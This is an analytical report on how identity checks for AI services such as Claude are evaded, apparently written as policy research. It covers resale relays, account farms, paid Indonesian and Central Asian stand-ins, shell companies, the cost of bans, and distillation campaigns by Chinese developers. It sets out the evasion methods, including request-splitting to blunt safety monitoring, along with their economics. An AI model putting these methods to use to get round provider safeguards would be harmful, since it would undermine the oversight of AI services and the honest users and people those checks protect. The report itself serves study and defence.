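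AI companies check their account holders, but a relay's customers don't hold accounts with those companies. Okta found that many relays require no personal information and accept cryptocurrency. Someone whom Anthropic has banned, or who would fail its document check, can therefore use Claude through a relay without being checked.

The AI company sees the relay's internet address and an account that may carry requests from many people. The relay can also split one customer's requests among several accounts, so no account holds a full record of what the customer did. If the company bans one of these accounts, the customer may notice only a brief interruption. Qian argues that this weakens safety monitoring as well as identity checks.

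Relays also lower the cost per customer of passing each check. An account farm can use one phone number to verify several accounts, and a relay can then use each account for several customers. If a number costs 26 cents and verifies three accounts, each serving 20 customers, the phone check costs less than half a cent per customer. A passport check that added $50 to the cost of each account would add only $2.50 per customer.

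Limits on how much each account can use the model make identity checks more effective. With a lower limit, a relay needs more accounts to serve the same number of customers, so it has to pay for more checks. But a low limit also restricts honest customers who use the model heavily.

### Lawful aggregators

Many legitimate companies also act as intermediaries between customers and AI companies. Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three* distinguishes three kinds. OpenRouter sells developers access to many models, and Vercel gives app developers one key and one bill for several models. Kong sells software that large companies run internally to control which employees and systems can use which model.

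Legitimate aggregators do some of the same technical work as relays. The main differences are that aggregators have permission and operate more openly. Qian writes that they charge standard rates under agreements with their suppliers. Zhang and colleagues counted a service as a relay only if it gave access in restricted regions, sold that access through its own credentials or credit, and didn't publish where it sent requests. They therefore excluded OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud.

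As CNAS pointed out, an AI company may not know who a lawful aggregator's end users are either. But the aggregator is normally a registered business with records, so the AI company or a court can ask it about a customer. By contrast, 15 of the 17 relays belonged to individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and only one had a valid corporate registration in China.

Relays generally break Chinese rules too, because AI services in China must register and undergo a security assessment. Qian reports that most relays skip both steps without punishment, but that the risk of punishment grows with the size of the business. That may be one reason the market has so many small operators.

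### Why resold access is so cheap

AI companies charge for API use by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. According to Qian, relays usually charge about 1 RMB (14 cents) for tokens that officially cost $1, and the overall discount is 70–90%. Okta reports the same range for discounts on subscriptions.

Some advertised prices are even lower. Lenhard found a package that offered $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 RMB (about $60), which is less than 2 cents per dollar of credit. His article gives the rate as "roughly $0.13 of usage per $1 spent", but this seems to be a mistake. The advertisement doesn't show what buyers received.

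Chinese developers call the relay business "one fish, three meals" because a relay can profit from the same customer in three ways. It can resell cheap access at a markup, cheat the customer on the model or the bill, and sell the customer's data.

The relay that resold promotional cloud credit also offered flat monthly plans. According to Okta, the relay said it could offer them because of the difference between what it paid under the credit and what it charged. However, a relay that secretly used cheaper models would have good reason to give the same explanation.

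Qian lists other cheap sources, including Anthropic's $5 credit for new API accounts, unused allowances that relays buy from other people, and discounts for companies and students. Lenhard adds customer-service chatbots that businesses have put online without strict limits. A relay can send its customers' requests through such a chatbot, and the business pays for them. Identity checks don't help here, because the account belongs to a real business that has done nothing wrong. Willison wants AI companies to offer strict spending caps, which would limit the loss.

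**Divided subscriptions.** A relay can buy a $200 monthly Claude subscription and split it among several customers, giving each an hourly quota. The subscription's usage allowance would cost much more at API prices. One commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?* guessed that a fully used allowance was worth more than ten times the subscription price.

If a $200 subscription provided $2,000 of usage, a relay could resell all of it at 14 cents per dollar for $280, and would break even after selling about 71%. Ordinary subscribers probably leave much of their allowance unused, but a relay can find enough customers to use nearly all of it. A ban halfway through the month could wipe out the profit.

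Qian's evidence for this practice comes from public discussions among developers, and the value of the allowance is a guess. But the arithmetic shows that a relay could offer a discount of about 86% without using stolen cards or fake models.

According to Lenhard, some account sellers pay with stolen cards, while others use their own and dispute the charge after using the service. Qian says accounts bought with stolen cards can cost a relay effectively nothing, although someone still has to get the card details and open the accounts.

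Criminals also steal access from existing customers. Okta describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill for usage he hadn't authorised and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million. In August 2026, Okta examined data stolen from 5,871 infected computers and found thousands of valid sign-in sessions for technology and AI companies, along with dozens of working API keys. The theft and sale of access are well documented, but it is unclear how much of the stolen access reaches relays. Qian couldn't determine the share that came from stolen cards either.

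A relay can advertise an expensive model and send requests to a cheaper one. *KBF* (2026), a paper on detecting such substitutions, points to the price gap between flagship and budget models as the incentive. If a relay charges 14% of the flagship's price and uses a model priced at 5% of the flagship's, it profits even when it pays full price for the cheaper model.

The relay may substitute every answer or only some. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) calls partial substitution mixed routing. Customers in China complain of "diluted" service, but they usually notice it only on complex tasks and have no simple way to prove it.

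**Inflated usage.** A relay can also charge a low price per token but bill for more tokens than the customer used. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, sent the same requests to 20 relays and to the official APIs. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official count. For one short question that the official API counted as 36 tokens, three relays reported about 4,400.

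Most of the extra tokens were cached, meaning the model had supposedly processed that text before, and cached tokens normally cost less. A fixed surplus might come from hidden instructions that the relay adds to each request, or from false counting. The surplus matters most for short questions, since an extra 4,200 tokens would add only about 4% to a programming request of 100,000 tokens.

Wu and colleagues could check account balances at six relays. All six charged exactly what their reported usage implied, but one reported thousands of extra tokens. A customer of that relay could check the bill against the price list and find nothing wrong.

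Some extra cost may be unintentional. AI companies charge much less when an account resends text it sent recently, such as the files in a programming project. When a relay moves a customer to a different account, the customer loses this discount. In either case, the advertised price can be misleading. A relay that charges 20% of the official price per token but doubles the number of tokens is charging 40%.

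A relay can keep logs of every request and answer that passes through it. Logs from programming agents are especially valuable because they contain real engineering problems, the model's attempts to solve them and the user's corrections. AI developers could use these logs to train other models. Several Chinese developers have said that relays offer cheap access mainly to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs.

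The evidence that relays sell logs is much weaker. Qian says that nobody has verified whether they do so systematically or who buys the logs, although she later writes that the data "demonstrably enters downstream markets". She points to public datasets of Claude's reasoning with no clear source, but people could have produced those through ordinary accounts. Okta also mentions income from logs, but cites Qian's article for it. Tests of relays can't settle the question, because a relay can store a conversation without changing the answer.

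Qian argues that relays need the income from selling logs to charge as little as 5–10% of the official price. That seems doubtful, because free credit could be enough. In the earlier example, an account farm spent 31 cents to obtain $100 of credit, so reselling it at even 5% of the official price would leave a large profit. Relays may sell logs, but their low prices are not good evidence that they do.

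### What customers receive

Zhang and colleagues found their 17 relays by searching for relay addresses in code that researchers had published with their papers. The relays appeared in 187 papers. The team then tested eight models at each of three popular relays with a fingerprinting program, which sends a model a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar.

In 11 of the 24 tests, the closest match was not the model the relay claimed to sell. In another three, the program identified the right model, but the match was unusually poor. The table shows the 11 mismatches.

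| Model sold | Closest match | Relays | Likely effect for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4 9B | 2 | Weaker model |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | Weaker model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | 1 | Weaker model |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 | No extended reasoning |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1 | Different release |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | Newer model |
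| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 | Larger model |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 | Larger model |

Only six of the mismatches clearly suggest a weaker substitute. In four, the program matched a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, which a relay would have little reason to supply. These four could be the program's mistakes or the result of careless routing. The 45.83% figure is therefore not a good estimate of how often relays cheat.

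Still, error alone probably doesn't explain the results. When Zhang and colleagues tried the program on models they controlled, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At the 3% rate, fewer than one of 24 honest tests would be wrongly flagged on average. But the trial covered only three of the models, so the error rate for the others could be higher.

Customers may not notice a substitute on easier tasks. Qwen2.5-7B scored 43% on a set of difficult science questions, close to the official GPT-4o-mini's 45%. On competition mathematics, it scored only 3%, compared with GPT-4o-mini's 14%.

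The largest drop in accuracy was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered about 84% of medical questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through each of the three relays. The fingerprint test identified the right model at all three, though Qian cites the drop as evidence of model swapping. The relays may have used the same supplier or changed the same setting. The researchers tested only three relays, although Qian describes the study as an audit of 17, and none of the models they tested was Claude.

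Wu and colleagues tested more relays and newer models. The 20 relays they tested offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than 95% of the official price, and the other ten charged about the official price or more. For each model, they selected 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and that cheaper models often missed. They asked each question five times and compared the answers with those from the official API.

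They flagged seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the others because, for at least one of the two models, the relay's answers differed from the official ones. This suggests that cheaper relays are less reliable, but the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07). The researchers also didn't choose the relays at random, and they required an English website and payment by card or PayPal, which excluded much of the Chinese market that Qian describes. The cheaper group included any relay with a discount of more than 5%, so the result is weak evidence about relays that charge a tenth of the official price.

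The worst of the flagged relays answered 41% of the Claude questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official API, while the smallest flagged difference was under 6 percentage points. When Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, they flagged six relays again, cleared three and flagged two new ones. Most of the flags that disappeared had been for small differences.

One of the newly flagged relays charged the official price and had passed the first test. In the second, its GPT-6 Astra was 25 points less accurate than the official model. When asked the same question about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes replied that the prize hadn't been awarded yet. This looks like mixed routing, in which some requests go to an older model, but the researchers couldn't confirm it.

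Passing the test doesn't prove that a relay always uses the model it advertises either. In simulations, Wu and colleagues replaced some of GPT-6 Astra's answers with answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. The test detected the substitution only 4% of the time when a quarter of the answers were replaced, and 78% of the time when half were. Other substitutes were much easier to detect. *KBF*, which uses a related method, reports detecting all 155 substitutions it tested, with no false alarms in 16 comparisons where the model was genuine. However, a relay could evade detection by recognising the test questions and sending them to the real model.

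A relay can make the genuine model fail the test by adding instructions or altering its settings, so a failure doesn't prove substitution. In an early trial, Wu and colleagues removed an instruction about refusing requests, and Claude Opus 5's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40. The distinction may not matter much to customers, who don't get the performance they paid for in either case.

A relay could also insert malicious code into an answer. The researchers screened 3,332 responses to programming and setup requests and confirmed no such case. However, four relays returned instructions for the customer's software to use a tool, even though the request had forbidden tool use. The researchers couldn't tell whether the relays or the models were responsible, and they didn't test long programming sessions, where an attack might be more likely.

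Customers who buy access to a frontier model through a relay don't always get that model. A relay that secretly uses a cheap open model instead is defrauding its customers, but it isn't helping them get around Anthropic's checks. Because relay sales include some of these substituted requests, it is harder to judge how badly relays undermine identity checks.

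## Passport and selfie checks, and the trade in stand-ins

A document and selfie check is harder to defeat in bulk than a phone check, because every new account needs a document and a matching face. Sellers have responded by recruiting stand-ins, people who pass the check for an account that someone else will use. In late 2026, recruits in Indonesia earned $1 to $2 for each Claude account they opened, while customers paid about $10 or more to have an account verified.

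### What the check establishes

Software examines the document for signs of forgery, looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera, and compares that person's face with the photo on the document. If all three checks work, the AI company learns a legal name and has good reason to think that the person it belongs to was present, neither of which it gets from a phone code.

The check can't establish that the person who passes it will be the one using the account. It takes a few minutes, and afterwards anyone with the login can use the account for months. The company could ask for a new selfie from time to time, but honest users would find that tiresome, and a buyer could pay the same stand-in again.

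Someone who puts their own photo on a forged document only has to get past the document examination, because their live face matches the photo. Someone with another person's genuine document has to fake the face. A stand-in uses their own genuine document and their own face, so even perfect software would let them through.

### How often software catches forgeries

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested commercial products for each part separately. It set a threshold that an effective product should meet, and a stricter goal.

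The products did best at matching faces to photos, with ten of 16 meeting the thresholds and five meeting the goals. The vendor Paravision reports that its product wrongly matched fewer than one in 10,000 impostors from a similar demographic group, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

Document examination had the worst results. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only two of seven products met the threshold for catching forgeries. One product accepted 13.8% of the forged documents. Another rejected more than 97% of the genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the forgeries. Microblink, which makes the best-performing product, gives its error rates as 0.88% of forgeries accepted and 3.15% of genuine documents rejected.

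These error rates matter more when users can retry, and Anthropic allows several attempts because most failures come from bad photos. A forged document with a 13.8% chance of passing each time would have a 36% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. At Microblink's error rate, the chance would be 2.6%. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because software that spots a flaw once will probably spot it again.

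The department tested genuine documents only from Maryland and California, while Anthropic accepts documents from most countries. The department also kept the vendors anonymous, so the results show how much products vary but not how well Persona, which runs Anthropic's check, detects forgeries.

Results for liveness detection fell in between. Three of six products that require the user to do something met the threshold for catching fakes, compared with one of 12 that judge an ordinary selfie, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. One of the six let no fakes through but also rejected about 6% of real people. Claude's check seems to be the kind that requires the user to do something, because Russian users describe having to turn their heads during the selfie.

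AI has made forged documents cheaper, but it isn't clear that it has made them good enough to pass identity checks. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on forged identity documents, mentions a seller who pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 AI-generated documents. That shows demand, but not how many of the documents passed a check. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) found that image generators could imitate a document's general look but got structural and forensic details wrong. According to Antipov's *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (2026), people on Chinese-language forums complain about the quality of AI-generated documents and warn that the services may be collecting their customers' photos.

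Tests of identity checks against synthetic faces come mostly from companies with something to sell, and a vendor has little reason to publish a test that its own product failed. In 2022 the security firm Sensity, which used its attack software to improve its own services, attacked ten identity-check products with deepfakes and found most of them severely vulnerable, according to Biometric Update's *Sensity alleges biometric onboarding providers downplaying deepfake threat*. In 2026 the vendor Incode published a test it described as independent, in which attackers using deepfakes, injected video and AI-generated documents never got past its mobile check (Biometric Update's *Incode mobile identity verification posts zero bypasses in adversarial testing*).

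Persona (2026) has released the most data on attempted fraud. It analysed about 27 million selfies that its software rejected as fraudulent in early 2026, for clients in many industries. In 86% of cases, the attacker had put a fake in front of the camera, such as a mask, a printed photo or a video playing on another screen. In the rest, the attacker had replaced the camera's feed with other footage. More than three quarters of the rejected selfies contained no AI-generated content. Attackers who replaced the feed used videos of real people about three times as often as AI-generated faces.

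These figures describe only the fraud that Persona caught. If its software misses good deepfakes more often than printed photos, deepfakes will look rarer than they are. Persona also counted every attempt, so a single group could account for a hundred thousand of them. A stand-in who holds their own passport and looks into their own phone wouldn't normally appear in the data.

### Chinese sellers and Indonesian recruits

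People were paying strangers to pass identity checks long before Claude had one. In *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng traces the practice to cryptocurrency exchanges. In 2019, Chinese reporters watched an investor in Beijing pay 600 yuan (about $90) for someone else's documents to qualify for a token sale. In 2021, a security researcher described a group that offered freelancers $5 to $10 per successful check. By 2024, recruiters in Indonesian Facebook groups were offering less than $2. Cheng puts the fall since 2019 at about 98%, but that compares what a buyer paid with what a worker was offered, so middlemen may account for much of the difference.

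Another precedent is Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's irises to make sure each account belongs to a different person. Qian reports that black-market sellers offered scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. In May 2026 she also wrote, based on informal conversations and desk research, that agents were travelling to Africa and Latin America to find people who would pass Claude's check.

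In November, a seller on the Chinese social network RedNote claimed to have ridden 1,500 km by motorcycle from Bali to Sumatra, paying villagers cash to verify Claude accounts. One photo showed several women in a house with phones beside them. The story spread widely, partly because of jokes about grandmothers who had never written code but held three Claude accounts. HK01's *Claude實名驗證催生灰色產業 帳號商疑赴印尼農村找大媽刷臉註冊* traced the story to the seller's own post and noted that two Indonesian publications, Tirto and Siberaman, did not think the photos proved any completed deal. As of 26 November, Antipov had found no independent confirmation.

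Cheng's investigation, published on 2 December, provides much stronger evidence. He matched one of the seller's images to a river bend in East Java and a photo taken by a companion to a restaurant in Sumatra, so at least part of the journey seems to have happened. The seller told him the team was looking for Indonesians to open and verify accounts for customers in China.

Cheng also interviewed two recruits, who had found the work on X. One, a 24-year-old woman, opened an account and bought a subscription with an email address and payment card that the brokers supplied. She earned 16,000 rupiah, or about $1. The other, a university student, recruited about 20 people. Each completed job paid 50,000 rupiah (just under $3), of which she kept 20,000. Neither knew who would use the accounts.

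The student said that a face check came up only on some devices, so many of these jobs may have involved no document check. Only the sellers linked the work to Chinese buyers, since the recruits dealt with intermediaries. But the sellers and recruits describe the same kind of work, and one broker told Cheng that he mostly used the people overseas who were already passing checks for his cryptocurrency customers, and that relays ordered verified accounts from him in batches.

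On 8 November, Siberaman counted 28 listings from 16 online sellers for help with Claude's identity check. One seller offered documents from Bangladesh, the Philippines, Kenya or Indonesia. These are sellers' claims, and Siberaman could not confirm that anyone had bought from an advertisement it examined on a second-hand marketplace.

### The Russian reports

In late October, Russian users reported that Anthropic had asked for their passports and then closed their accounts. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* traced the story to two users, one on Reddit and one on Twitter. The Reddit user said he lived in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, and had paid for another month two days earlier. The Twitter user seemed to be in Russia, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Other Russians living abroad described similar experiences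 in the comments.

RIAMO's *Claude блокирует россиян после проверки паспортов* called the closures "mass" blocking, but it relied on Baza, a Telegram news channel, and its only detailed example was the same man in New Zealand. Many Russian users did lose their accounts that month, but there is much less evidence that a Russian passport was enough to trigger a ban. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* mentions users who passed with Russian driving licences, and CNews' *В России расцвел хитрый бизнес по преодолению запрета россиянам пользоваться ИИ Claude* (2026) says that the bans hit people who connected through a VPN. Anthropic may already have had reason to ban these users because of their location, with the document check as the last step before the ban.

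A month later, on 25 November, Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) reported that intermediaries were recruiting citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan on building sites and in factories as stand-ins to verify accounts for Russians. It gave the price as 4,000 to 5,000 roubles. A day later, CNews gave a price of 5,000 to 10,000 roubles and added Belarus, Armenia and Kazakhstan to the list of countries.

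Both articles credit Baza, so they amount to one report, and neither quotes a stand-in or a customer. The story is still plausible, since the Indonesian trade works in much the same way and Russia has many workers from countries where Anthropic offers Claude. The articles give different prices, so either figure is only a rough indication. Some sellers may provide nothing. Belyi (2026), in *Код вне доступа*, reported that fraudsters were selling Russians fake Claude accounts.

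### Shell companies

A seller can also put a company between the user and Anthropic. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* cites a report by the South Korean newspaper The Chosun that resellers have created shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States, which then sign business agreements with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service. This account is second-hand and weaker evidence than Cheng's interviews, but it is consistent with Anthropic's complaint in 2025 that Chinese firms were getting access through subsidiaries outside China.

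A shell company can have a genuine registration number and a director with a genuine passport, so it may pass business verification. A shell company probably costs more to set up than a personal account, but one company can serve many users, and heavy use looks less odd from a business than from an individual.

Anthropic clarified its ban on companies controlled from unsupported countries in rules that took effect on 12 November 2026. According to CNews, the ban covers employees of Russian companies even when they work abroad. A director who fronts for someone else can hide who controls a company, in effect acting as a stand-in for the whole firm.

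### Prices

| What the price covers | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One US phone code, average | $0.26 | Cambridge index |
| Recruit's pay for one Claude account, Indonesia | About $1 to $1.63 | Cheng |
| Claude identity check, cheapest listing | 65 yuan (about $10) | Cheng |
| Claude identity check at one online shop | $20 | Cheng |
| Personal data, document and video selfie, sold as a package in 2025 | $12 | Persona |
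| Claude identity check, Russia | 4,000–5,000 roubles | Life.ru |
| Claude identity check, Russia | 5,000–10,000 roubles | CNews |
| Finished Claude Pro account in an Indonesian's name | 350 yuan (about $53) | HK01 |

The document check raises costs a great deal. Even the cheapest listing costs nearly 40 times as much as a US phone code. At about 80 roubles to the dollar, the lower Russian range is $50 to $63, or roughly 190 to 240 times the price of a code. In Indonesia, an account tied only to a phone can cost almost nothing. In October, police there arrested a man who, according to JPNN's *Polda Jatim Bongkar Jual Beli Akun WhatsApp dan Telegram*, had sold WhatsApp accounts for 500 to 5,000 rupiah, or about 3 to 27 cents.

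A recruit's pay of $1.63 is about 8% of the shop's $20 fee, though nobody has shown that the shop used these recruits. The rest has to cover recruiters, failed checks, profit and perhaps some refunds. It also leaves room for the price to fall if more sellers compete.

Finding enough people may be a bigger obstacle than paying them. If each person could verify only one account, as OpenAI requires, a farm with 10,000 accounts would need 10,000 stand-ins. At 50,000 rupiah each, they would cost about $27,000, which is ten times as much as US phone codes for the same accounts but still affordable for a large operation. The farm would also need 500 recruiters as productive as the student, whereas software can order the phone codes automatically.

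### What happens when the account is banned

A $50 check split among 20 of a relay's customers costs each of them $2.50, but bans add to that cost. The table shows the monthly cost per person if the operator replaces every banned account. The last column also includes a $200 subscription for each new account, assuming no refunds.

| Account lasts | Check only, one user | Check only, 20 buyers | Check and subscription, 20 buyers |
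|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $50.00 | $2.50 | $12.50 |
| 7 days | $214.29 | $10.71 | $53.57 |
| 1 day | $1,500.00 | $75.00 | $375.00 |

A ban within a week raises the cost of the check from $2.50 to $10.71 per buyer, which many programmers would still pay. Losing the rest of the subscription costs much more. In the earlier example of a divided subscription, a relay took in $280 a month from a $200 plan. A $50 check would reduce its profit from $80 to $30. If a ban came after seven days, the relay would have taken in about $65 and lost about $185 overall.

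The speed of the ban therefore matters more than the price of the stand-in. If passing the check costs $50, the account has to last about 27 days for the relay to break even, and if it costs $10, the account still has to last 22 or 23. A quick ban is less effective against someone who is after free credit, because they may be able to spend it all on the first day.

Sellers usually leave this risk with the buyer. One warned that an account might be banned immediately after it passed the check, and offered no refund. HK01 found another that guaranteed only the first login. Xiaopai Liu, who runs a small software company in China, told Cheng that he had lost nearly 20 Claude accounts. For a while he bought replacements. He has since added three accounts for Google's Gemini, partly because a new version solved a problem that Claude hadn't, and says that if he loses another Claude account, he might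 spend the money on Gemini instead.

It is unclear how Anthropic finds the verified accounts it bans. In September, Persona introduced a tool that re-examines suspicious checks after users have passed them. Antipov notes that nobody outside the companies knows whether Anthropic uses it or how many stand-ins it catches.

### Privacy and the exposure at Persona

A stolen passport scan does more lasting damage than a stolen password, because the victim can't change their face. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm identity and meet its safety and legal obligations, doesn't train models on it, and limits by contract what its partners can do with it, but users can't check most of this.

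In February 2026, security researchers found 53 megabytes of Persona's source code on a publicly accessible server for government clients. *OpenAI Non-Announcement* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, contains an AI-written summary of their findings, so its details may be unreliable. It does not report any exposed passports or selfies. According to the summary, the code could run 269 different checks, compare selfies with the faces of politicians, and file reports of suspicious activity with the US Treasury. It also let clients keep lists of faces for up to three years, whereas OpenAI's privacy policy gave a maximum of one year.

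The code shows what Persona's software can do, but not what it does with the selfie of a ChatGPT or Claude user. The researchers found no confirmed link between OpenAI's screening and the reports to the government. The exposure is better evidence of carelessness than of surveillance, though carelessness is a serious fault in a firm that stores passports.

Deleting passport and selfie images quickly would reduce the damage from a leak, but it would also make stand-ins harder to catch. A company can recognise the same face on a second account only if it has kept some record of that face from the first.

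### People the check excludes

Some lawful users don't have a document that Anthropic accepts, because it refuses digital IDs, expired documents and temporary paper ones. Others have a valid document that the software rejects. Even the best product in the US government's test rejected about one genuine document in 32.

Anthropic checks only some users and lets them retry, use another document or contact support. This limits how many people are affected, but does little for those who depend on the service for work. The Russian in New Zealand said he received no explanation for his ban. Such treatment could also lead people who were entitled to their own accounts to hire stand-ins.

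### Harm to stand-ins

A stand-in earns a dollar or two for giving their face, name and document number to a stranger. Qian warns that criminals can reuse these to open bank accounts, invent employment records or make deepfakes, and that the stand-in may bear the legal consequences. Persona says that many of the real people in fraudulent videos were tricked into sharing a selfie, or took payment without fully understanding what it was for.

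The danger extends beyond AI. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a similar trade in Europe, where recruiters seek people with local identity documents to open accounts on platforms that pay for AI training work. The Indonesian network was also verifying accounts for cryptocurrency exchanges before Anthropic introduced Claude's check. AI companies didn't create this market, but each new service that requires a passport gives recruiters another reason to visit the same villages.

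The companies could reduce the harm by stating clearly during the selfie check, in the stand-in's language, which account the check is for and what could happen if someone else uses it. That might not deter many stand-ins. Bagong Suyanto, an Indonesian sociologist, told Cheng that people who do informal work often don't ask who is paying, especially when the amount is small.

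## Who uses farmed accounts and what for

Most people who use farmed accounts seem to be ordinary users in countries where AI companies don't offer their models, especially China. Companies that train rival models account for the largest known volumes of use. There are also documented cases involving criminals and state-linked groups, although criminals often use stolen accounts instead. Nobody has counted the buyers, so this ranking relies on descriptions of the market and on cases that AI companies chose to publish.

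### Ordinary users and discount seekers

Qian found that relays in China serve professors, students, tech workers, independent developers and hobbyists. She notes that Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026. CNAS scanned the internet for the software that relays run on and found unusually many copies in Singapore and Hong Kong, so some of Singapore's apparent use probably comes from China. But Singapore also has many programmers and regional headquarters, so it is hard to tell how much of the use comes from China.

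CNAS found that one reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had completed more than 50,000 transactions. Even if the average customer bought ten times, the reseller would have had more than 5,000 customers, far more than the number of companies accused of distillation.

People looking for a discount are harder to distinguish from other users, because relays in China offer both a low price and access that customers can't buy officially. The two resellers that Okta examined had about 1,850 users in total. The Hacker News lists cost, access restrictions and privacy as possible motives, but the user counts don't show how many people had each motive.

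Even users with links to hostile governments mostly do ordinary work. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a search through 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions". The search found about 35 research efforts, most of them civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses.

### The February 2026 distillation cases

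Anthropic made its first detailed accusations of distillation in February 2026. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and the model's answer.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought | Anthropic's grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
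| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Data attached to requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision | Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

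The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Spread over a month, that is 22 a day, which wouldn't look unusual for a programmer. But usage varied widely. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, producing worked examples that another model could learn to imitate. It also had Claude grade answers so the grades could serve as rewards for training a model by trial and error. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

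The developers reached Claude through commercial relays. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those from unrelated customers. The accounts counted in a developer's campaign may therefore have served other customers too.

Other American companies reported similar activity. OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of disguised distillation in a memo to a House committee that month, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning. CNAS notes that Google did not name the actors.

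### Alibaba and the later campaigns

In a letter to US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, of the largest distillation campaign it had seen. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) dates the campaign from 22 April to 5 June and puts its volume at 28.8 million exchanges. Reuters, which saw the letter, put the number of accounts at almost 25,000, which works out to an average of about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day. The Next Web reported that the campaign targeted software engineering and the ability to carry out long tasks independently (*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*).

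Anthropic's September report contains much larger figures and accuses seven Chinese developers. It gives a volume for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 in use at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
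| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the developers. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's rate. Alibaba's total also overlaps with the figure in the June letter, so the two can't be added. Either Alibaba's campaign grew after the letter or Anthropic had at first found only part of it.

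Alibaba used its accounts much more intensively at the peak, when it generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or up to 850 per account. Heavier use makes an account easier to notice, but it also spreads the cost of passing an identity check over more exchanges.

Anthropic also reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the answers for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model and didn't know their requests went through farmed accounts. Some of them sent Claude confidential company data.

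SenseTime, one of the seven developers, bought records of Claude conversations from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' requests. MiniMax, another of the seven, set up its own relay through a shell company, in Anthropic's view to collect conversations. When Qian wrote about relays in the spring, the sale of logs was still mostly a rumour among developers. Anthropic's account is stronger evidence that relays sell logs, though it doesn't show how many do.

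### How well the accusations hold up

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using IP addresses, data attached to requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. These are sensible grounds, especially where several point to the same developer. But Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust its analysis. It also competes with the companies it accused, and used the cases to argue for the chip export controls it already supported.

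The accused companies have said little, though their silence does not confirm the accusations. The three developers named in February did not reply to requests for comment from Fox News for *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, and TechInformed found no public response from them. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. All four later did not answer questions from CNBC, according to Adevărul.

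Some critics doubt that Anthropic is in a position to complain. Fortune (2026) questioned where the boundary lies between distillation and standard industry practice, and Anthropic had settled a lawsuit over books it used to train Claude. These points are relevant to whether distillation is unfair, but not to whether the accounts were fraudulent.

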